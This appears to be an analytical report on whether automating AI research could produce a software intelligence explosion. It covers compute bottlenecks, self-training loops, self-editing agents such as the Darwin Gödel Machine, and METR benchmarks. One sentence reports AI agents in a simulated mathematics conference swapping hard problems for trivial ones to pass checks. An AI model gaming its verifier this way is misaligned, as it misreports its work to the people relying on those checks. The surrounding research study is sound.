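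The two answers differ because the price of computing power fell sharply, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages as models grew. Over the same years, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. If companies spent a larger share of their budgets on computing power as it got cheaper, they must have been buying a great deal of it in place of labour, but if they spent a larger share on experiments as these got more expensive, they must have found experiments hard to do without.

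The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they took a ratio from one press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate near zero therefore depends on how headcount moved with wages and chip prices, which is weak evidence about experiments. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu partly guessed which chips each company used. Growth in training runs also accounts for much of the variation, which leaves little for prices to explain.

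### The case from manufacturing and the replies to it

Researchers at Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited a study that put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. They argued that with this value, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson, in his note for Forethought, reconstructs the argument with the calculation above and finds that at σ = 0.7, no amount of labour makes research more than about six times as fast. The economic estimates he knows of run from ρ = −1.2 to ρ = −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times.

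Davidson's simplest reply is that manufacturing data cover too narrow a range. They usually compare cases where labour per machine differs by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find methods that suit their new mix of inputs. A factory may need decades to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since finding out which new methods work would itself take experiments.

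He also argues that the low estimates are hard to believe, because at σ = 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers arriving tomorrow would speed up progress only sixfold. These researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing runs early, optimise every piece of code and think of much better algorithms, and most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. He therefore rejects a maximum speed-up below 10 and doubts one below 30, which leads him to a σ between about 0.83 and 1. However, these are judgements about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply hold that the maximum is low.

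The most useful reply comes from the past decade, when training runs grew faster than the world's total supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year and the chip supply 3.3-fold, that number falls by about a quarter every year. Forethought's note argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, and that it did not.

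This is good evidence against the idea that near-frontier experiments set a strict limit on progress. But total experiment compute kept growing over the same decade, so the record does not show that progress would continue if the supply of new chips stopped.

Davidson's last reply is that AI can improve by several routes, such as better tools built around a finished model, and that a bottleneck has to block all of them. Despite compute bottlenecks, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion, in which effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. He expects chips to matter little early on, because values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the difference seems to appear sooner in the table above, where a thousand times the labour raises research effort 32-fold at σ = 1 but only 10-fold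 at σ = 0.83.

### Work that has to happen in order

Research takes time even when chips are plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Similarly, a training run is a long series of calculations in which each step depends on the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs at the same time but do not necessarily make each run shorter.

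In standard growth models such as the Jones equation, a company with enough researchers can progress as fast as it likes, even when λ is below 1. Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can work usefully at once. That ceiling rises with better tools for dividing up the work, coordinating it and combining the results, such as software that lets a team of AI agents share a project.

If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

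AIs doing research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. But for now they think too much alike. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Experiments that could settle it

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that more statistical analysis of messy historical data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improved an algorithm. They also called for tests of how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones, and of how much progress comes from better data.

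Gundlach's team, and Patel and Han, have since done some of this work at small scale, but the experiment that bears directly on σ has still not been run. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed data from a trial that randomises the amounts of labour and experiment compute among the data they wanted, and noted that such a trial would be expensive. They suggest reducing the cost by using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

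Doubling the number of researchers is unlikely to reveal much about σ, though. If labour and chips have equal weights and the number of chips is fixed, doubling labour raises research effort by 38 per cent at σ = 0.71 and by 41 per cent at σ = 1, a difference that no survey or small trial could detect. With a hundred times the labour, effort rises about fourfold at σ = 0.71 and tenfold at σ = 1. A laboratory can't hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it can run one AI agent and then a hundred on the same research problem with the same experiment budget.

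Trammell proposes a similar experiment, in which increasingly large groups of AI agents would try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model, within a fixed period. The period has to be fixed because research gets harder as easy improvements run out, and a longer trial would mix that effect with the effect of duplicated work. In July 2026, he wrote that the question had "barely been studied". A result for NanoGPT would not show whether the same methods work for the largest models.

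### The slower loop through money

The arguments so far assume a fixed number of chips, but companies keep buying more. A more capable model brings in revenue or investment, which the company spends on chips and data that help it produce a still more capable model. This economic feedback loop is slower than the software loop because chips and data centres take time to build.

The economic feedback loop, in which revenue pays for more computing power, can run without any new algorithms. Growth would accelerate if a 1 per cent increase in training compute raised a company's revenue by more than 1 per cent and the company increased its investment in proportion. Economic loops too weak to accelerate growth alone can still add to the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues derive that the combined strengths of the software and economic loops must exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Their rough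 calibration puts the software loop at no more than about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add at least 0.4. They have not yet estimated the strength of the economic loops.

Forethought estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration once AI has automated AI research. It puts the chance at about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and about 80 per cent for making more chips. It therefore considers a loop through chips more likely to keep going, but each round takes much longer. In the wider model of Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive when feedback between research sectors and feedback through the economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

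According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the company committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total.

Most of this spending is still a bet on future revenue. AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year, but investors have paid for much of the spending. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Wachter calculates that if the latest investments only just break even, productivity will rise in the near term by a factor of about 2.7, far more than most firms have seen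 so far. If the returns disappoint, investment could shrink well before the technology reaches a limit.

Even with enough money, it takes time to make chips and construct buildings. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Bigger projects take longer to complete, and Epoch AI argues that this slows growth further because investors prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and see the returns before paying for the next. In a discussion of what AI might be like by 2040, an Epoch AI researcher expected the fivefold yearly growth in computing power to slow within about two years.

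Chip makers could probably afford to expand faster. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone would cover everything that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, had invested in the previous three years. But to expand faster, TSMC would have to believe that demand will last as long as its factories do.

Electricity is a further constraint. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of building a factory that produces a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year's output would need 52 gigawatts, about a tenth of the average electricity consumption of the United States. Data centres also need sites, and local opposition has become an obstacle. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected. The projects cancelled in this way over three years were worth $85 billion. Developers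 can move some of them elsewhere, but that takes time.

The size of the economy is a more distant limit. Productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for the continued rise in AI investment, a problem the economist Basil Halperin calls "running out of GDP." If OpenAI's spending of $50 billion tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029 and $36 trillion in 2032, which is more than the United States now produces in a year. Spending has to stop growing at that rate well before then unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Once it slows, computing power can grow only as fast as the economy grows and chips get cheaper.

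Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress if experiments were the bottleneck. They use the Jones equation but replace research labour with experiment compute, so algorithms improve only as fast as computing power allows. The growth rate of METR's time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. For example, if yearly growth in compute fell from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would take about two and a half years to double.

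They checked one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. As predicted, a given percentage increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by a roughly constant percentage, though the gains tapered off for the largest models. They did not test the assumption that labour does not limit progress.

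Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability would arrive in 2033 rather than 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the milestone would come seven years later than the existing trend suggests. They assumed that there would be no software intelligence explosion, so these delays would apply only if AI researchers cannot find a way around the shortage of experiments.

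## Experiments that remove human labels and human judges

More chips don't help a model learn without feedback on which of its outputs are good. People have long provided this feedback by labelling data and rating answers, but they work much more slowly than computers. If relying on people were the main limit on AI progress, progress should speed up once AI systems took over these jobs. Researchers have tested parts of this idea since 2017, beginning with board games, where the rules determine who has won.

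### Self-play in board games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random moves. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it learned from about five million games against itself and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The training took three days, Axios reported in *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

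Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero. Its training repeats a cycle:

1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. A search uses the network to explore possible continuations, which gives better move probabilities than the network's own.
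3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules score the result as a win, draw or loss.
4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimate closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, using computing power in place of human examples. During training, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated games while 64 newer ones trained the networks. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours, and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in under two.

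Progress was very fast, but it did not keep accelerating. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days, according to a 2017 summary of the research, also titled *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It had gone from random moves to well past 3,739 in the first three days, so the remaining 37 days added less than 1,450 points. That is still an enormous gain, since a player 1,450 points behind should win only about one game in 4,000. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, and its rating rose much more slowly after that. Part of this slowdown is due to frequent draws between strong players, which compress the chess ratings.

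Self-play worked so well because the rules of a game determine who won, however strong the players are. No human judge has to understand the moves, and the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. But self-play improved only the player, while the learning method that people had designed stayed the same. A stronger Go program is no better at designing Go programs, and it cannot transfer its skill to another game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

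### How language models train on their own output

Language models can run a similar loop by generating answers, scoring them and retraining on the good ones. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers gave it about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and a program kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was correct. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the kept reasoning and used this new model to generate the next round.

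People no longer had to write thousands of explanations, but they still supplied the questions and answers. After 16 rounds, the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.3 per cent for a model trained on answers alone. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent over 36 rounds, an average of 0.2 points per round.

The basic loop stalls when the model can't solve any new problems, because it learns nothing from its failures. Zelikman and his colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had missed and asked it to reason towards that answer. This helped greatly with addition but raised the school mathematics score only to 10.7 per cent. A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. On multiple-choice questions with five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, and the filter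 keeps those correct guesses.

Many tasks have no answer key. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that human ratings would eventually hold back training, since superhuman systems would need superhuman feedback. They had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each request and score them itself, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Three rounds improved both its answers and its judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model also judged its own judgements and trained on the better ones.

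Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the human questions as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that invents mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver tries each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the "pseudo-label", a stand-in for the correct answer. If p is the share of attempts that agree with the pseudo-label, the Challenger's reward is

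1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for repeating similar problems. The reward is highest when p is one half, so the Challenger learns to write problems at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of the ten attempts agreed.

### Gains from round to round

The table shows how many percentage points each round added. The first two rows are based on win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, where a separate model compares each answer with a reference answer. The other two are based on average scores on mathematics tests, so the rows can be compared only by how their gains change from round to round.

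| Experiment | Starting score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | +4.0 | +3.5 | +4.5 | +0.6 |
| Meta-rewarding, Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | +4.9 | +4.8 | +2.8 | +4.0 |
| R-Zero, separate Challenger and Solver | 42.6 | +5.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −2.6 |
| R-Zero, one model in both roles | 42.6 | +4.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −1.7 |

None of the four experiments shows gains that keep growing. Meta-rewarding comes closest to a steady pace, and its answers stayed about 2,000 characters long, so longer answers do not explain its gains. But its first gain includes the effect of initial training on answers that people had ranked, and four rounds are too few to show whether the pace would have lasted. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), another model that judged its own answers rose from 20.3 to 21.8 per cent on the same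 benchmark, then fell to 16.9 per cent in the third round. That experiment reused the same requests in every round, which may have contributed to the fall.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion parameters change its own weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts. They gave the model its graded answers and tools to inspect and edit itself, but blocked all ordinary training. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. On 490 unseen mathematics problems, the edit from the second session raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and the one from the eighth raised it by 6.6. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves.

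The rising scores do not show compounding, because every session started again from the original weights. The eighth session's edit replaced the second's rather than building on it. The edit only added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and after that fewer answers hit the length limit. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, the model had failed to finish 80.5 per cent of its answers, but 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. The edit may therefore have helped the model use abilities it already had. People supplied the graded answers, and software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model could submit it.

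*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a more recursive design, in which the system keeps a successful edit and the edited model writes the next one. It notes that the improved model rarely took over this job in earlier work. In a similar approach, AI agents rewrite the code around a model but leave its weights unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues survey the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and conclude that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing new ones, but that nobody has yet established reliable acceleration.

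### Why self-training breaks down

A model that judges its own answers can become too lenient. Suppose it rates two answers 3 and 4 out of 5, so training favours the second. If it later becomes more lenient and gives both a 5, its average score rises, but training no longer favours either answer. Training the judge along with everything else, as *J-Zero* (2026) does, may keep it useful for longer, but its judgments still need to be checked against some outside standard to find its errors.

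Pseudo-labels fail in a different way, because the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose that three of ten attempts at a hard problem are correct and five share the same mistake. The mistake wins the vote and becomes the label, and R-Zero keeps the problem for training because five attempts agree. The Solver then becomes more likely to repeat the error. Its votes are least reliable on problems at the edge of its ability, which are also the problems that should teach it the most. In R-Zero, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 71 per cent in the first round to 56, 49 and then 42 per cent.

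Wrong labels only partly explain the decline. Huang and his colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when about 71 per cent of its labels were correct, whereas one with 4 billion was still improving at 49 per cent. They suspect training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases. When a model keeps learning from its most common answers, unusual approaches become rarer, and it may never rediscover one it needs later. Removing the penalty for repetitive problems cut the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8 per cent. Using a single model in both roles produced worse labels from the start, perhaps because the model was overconfident about problems it had written.

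The larger models in R-Zero lasted longer before their performance declined, so today's frontier models might sustain many more rounds. Companies can also add human corrections and data from other models, which these experiments deliberately left out. Self-generated data can be valuable even when it can't replace other data. In R-Zero, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when self-training preceded training on human-labelled problems than when it trained on the labelled problems alone.

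### Data as a bottleneck

If labels and practice tasks account for much of AI's past progress, a shortage of them could slow the feedback loop. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that analysts credit algorithms with gains that came from better data. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design and training setup. He attributes the difference mostly to larger datasets that target the skills developers want, and compares Qwen3 to a child drilled by its parents for an exam. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* likewise calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, because the term also covers better data.

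Such data can take a lot of human work. Millidge notes that the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from large AI companies. They pay doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers. Developers also copy websites such as Airbnb so that models can practise on them. Millidge finds it plausible that this spending grows three- to fourfold a year. If so, estimates of the return to research that count only laboratory staff leave out a fast-growing input and are probably too high.

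He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same computing power. Patel and Han have since done this at small scale and found that data contributed more than three times as much as model design. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so better data helped old designs about as much as new ones. But larger models may benefit less from careful selection, since they have more spare capacity for mediocre text. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web crawl, and filtering a fixed collection can bring only limited gains.

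AI systems could take over much of this work. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that automated researchers could test many data improvements by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. This would still require compute, but very little human labour. AI systems can also create practice tasks. The model in *Absolute Zero* (2025) generates its own coding problems and learns to solve them without outside data. An AI system could also break one function in a working program and use the program's existing tests to check each repair.

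This approach is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research project. An AI system can generate thousands of proposals, but it may take years to find out which ones are good. Generating tasks therefore removes the data bottleneck only where the system can also generate a trustworthy way to score them. Experts who now write answers could instead design and audit scoring systems. This would let each expert supervise much more training, but the training would still need experts.

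Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck but mention evidence that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data. If so, better algorithms would ease a data shortage.

### What a machine can and cannot check

Mathematics is the clearest example outside games of a field with a mechanical verifier. The AI-generated proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in 2026 came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean rejects failed proofs, so an AI system can produce a million of them without misleading anyone. A correct proof is also new training material whose quality doesn't depend on the judgment of a person or model.

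Even so, Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, not whether that statement expresses what mathematicians meant or whether the result is worth having. Bugs in the checking software are another risk, as in the simulated mathematics conference where AI agents learned to swap hard problems for trivial ones. In other fields, automated scores leave out more of what makes a result correct or useful.

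| Work | What can score it | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Nothing that matters to winning |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the statement is correct and important |
| Software | A test suite | Untested situations and code that is hard to maintain |
| New network designs | A training run | Gains that appear only in larger runs |
| Choosing research directions | Expert judgement, then years of results | The value of projects nobody tried |

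Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, cites a study in which verification made up between 75 and 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. When verifying a change means training a large model, replacing the human judge with an automatic test saves little time, because the available chips then limit how fast changes can be tested.

AI research includes work from almost every row of the table. A program can easily measure whether new code makes a chip run faster, but there is no comparable test for whether to abandon a line of research. If AI systems improve only at work that programs can easily check, the remaining work could hold back the feedback loop.

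### Narrow and broad acceleration

Self-improvement could also succeed without equally fast progress elsewhere, because the loop requires only *narrow* capabilities, those that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give a separate condition for *broad* capabilities, those that matter to the wider economy.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of each gain in algorithmic efficiency carries over to them. The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The condition for each kind of acceleration is:

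narrow: direct effect of past discoveries + narrow capability loop > 1

broad: direct effect + narrow capability loop + change in pass-through > 1

The last term is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less with ordinary work. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the last term is −0.3. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency itself grow about 15 per cent faster but cuts the pass-through by about 19 per cent, so broad capabilities grow about 7 per cent more slowly.

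Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But progress on easily checked tasks might eventually spread to harder ones. In one small example, R-Zero's Challenger wrote only mathematics problems, yet the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2 per cent. Those tests also have definite correct answers, so the improvement is only weak evidence about work that people have to judge.

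## Experiments in which AI systems carry out AI research

Training a model on its own answers can make it better at mathematics, but people still design the training. Since 2025, researchers have given AI systems parts of the design work, such as rewriting the software around a model, speeding up training code, or taking a research project from idea to paper. These experiments come closer to recursive self-improvement because the improved system could in principle do the next round of research.

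### The better-improver test

An AI agent that raises its score on a coding test has become better at coding, but its gains compound only if it also becomes better at improving agents. To test this directly, researchers can have system A produce an improved system, B, and then give A and B identical copies of some starting system to improve with the same budget. B passes if its results are reliably better than A's.

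A system can get better at its task without getting better at improving itself. For example, an agent that got better at writing poetry would probably be no better at editing its own code. Even if a system did get better at improving itself once, that would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires each gain to more than offset the rising difficulty of the next.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

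Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove such things about an agent based on a language model, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead. What it edits is the harness, the code around a model that supplies instructions, tools and memory. Each round has four steps:

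1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more.
4. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to change existing software, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had built finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. The new harness also improved the scores of models not used in the run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0 per cent with the original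 harness and 59.5 per cent with the new one.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version's gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the agents in the full system had become better at rewriting agents as well as at coding. This amounts to passing the test in coding, where it is easiest to pass because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task.

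In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the result to other kinds of work. In the DGM, agents cannot edit the hand-written procedure that turns test results into an instruction about what to change. A hyperagent combines the agent that does the task and the agent that does the rewriting in a single program, and it can edit both. Over 100 rounds, hyperagents' scores rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting which papers a conference would accept, and from 0.06 to 0.37 at designing rewards to train simulated robots. Part of the first gain is trivial, since the original agent scored 0 only because it did not answer in the required format.

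The team then tested how well the rewriting agents from these runs could improve agents at an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each rewriting agent and had it produce up to 50 new agents. The original rewriting agent and those from a version of the DGM that people had adapted to paper review and robotics usually achieved no gain. The rewriting agents that had evolved as hyperagents achieved large gains, having developed methods useful for any task, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking how well earlier versions performed.

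This result passes the test more clearly than the DGM's did, because the skill carried over to a new field. But the improver it was compared with was easy to beat, since it rarely raised an agent's score above zero in 50 attempts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also compared only the start and end of one process, and say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Later designs also select agents for their ability to improve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses which agents to modify using a measure based on their descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can be chosen if its descendants do well.

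### A research agent against a strong rival

The company Weco used a much stronger baseline in its own test of AIDE², a system that improves an agent that does machine-learning research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second research agent rewrites the first one's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent beats all earlier ones on data that the agent never sees.

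In eight days without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites of the research agent and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The new agent divided its budget better between new ideas and refinements of old ones. It also replaced the full history of its work with short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

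The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of them, improving a physics-based weather model, was unlike anything in the run. The final agent improved the model's forecasting skill by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.40 for the human-built one.

A better harness helps some models more than others. On a programming-contest benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness outscored the more expensive Claude Fable 5 with the original one. On a machine-learning engineering benchmark, however, the new harness gave Fable 5 no clear gain. If stronger models benefit less from a better harness, this kind of self-improvement may yield less as models advance.

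The seven improvements came in rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not come faster as the run went on. There was little reason to expect them to, because Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, and the agents it improved were never used in its place.

Weco tested that handover separately, in what it calls an ignition test. The team took the best agent from the first 50 rounds and had both that agent and the human-built one try to improve it, in three runs of 50 rounds each. The average final grades were 0.780 with the new agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-built one. The new agent came close to its final grade after about 20 rounds and the human-built one after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to establish a difference. More runs would have been too expensive.

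AIDE² produced an agent that was better at research, but did not show that this agent was better at improving other agents. Still, the agent, which a machine had largely redesigned, did about as well at improving others as one that took engineers two years to develop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise concludes that studies have not yet turned progress on research tasks into sustained gains in research ability.

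### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

Google's AlphaEvolve improves other programs rather than itself. It keeps a population of candidate programs, and language models alter the better ones to create new candidates. An evaluator then scores each candidate. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites two of AlphaEvolve's results at Google. The first is a 23 per cent speedup of an important kernel (a small program that performs one calculation on a chip) used to train Gemini models. The second is a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing power.

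AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so when it speeds up Gemini's training, the feedback loop includes the model as well as its harness. The loop is weak, though. If the kernel took up 5 per cent of a training run, making it 23 per cent faster would shorten the run by about 1 per cent. The 0.7 per cent gain in the data centres matches about two days' growth in the world's AI computing capacity. We can't tell from either gain whether the next Gemini made AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements.

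People also have to set up each problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematical projects in which experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

| System | What people kept fixed | Time or cost | Better-improver test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Language models, coding tests, rule for choosing parents | About two weeks per run on SWE-bench, plus large fees for using the models | Passed within coding |
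| Hyperagents | Language models, tests, rule for choosing parents | 100 rounds per run, five runs | Passed in a new field, against a weak rival |
| AIDE² | Language models, rewriting agent, research tasks, selection rule | Eight days for the main run | Inconclusive against a strong rival |
| AlphaEvolve | Problem, starting program, evaluator | Months of expert time on some mathematical problems | Not tested |

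Unlike the systems in the self-training experiments, none of these systems retrained its own model during a run. People chose what counted as an improvement.

### Comparing AI agents with human researchers

Other experiments measure how well AI agents do research, regardless of what the research is meant to improve. RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same research-engineering tasks. The agents did better with short time limits and the humans did better with long ones. The models tested are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern on harder problems.

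METR (2026) turned the pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

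METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contestants had spent about 140 hours on six changes that together saved 9.8 per cent of the training time. METR used this and an AI model's estimates for the other records to arrive at about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent saved, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave agents 32 chips and up to $10,000 each, and had them start from the March 2026 record.

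GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had an expenditure horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, gains equal to one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's.

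The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain costs people $1,000, the horizons fall to $160 for GPT-5.5 and $120 for Opus 4.8. If it costs $10,000, they rise to $9,400 and $14,400. The percentage gains are more informative, and they show that agents working alone had little effect on a heavily optimised problem. Agents might have done better working with people, but METR did not test this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

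METR's human data also provide an estimate of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find in the growth models. As the record fell from about three minutes to one and a half, each further 1 per cent reduction took roughly the same amount of work, which would put β near zero over this range. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range, and the estimates of working time are rough.

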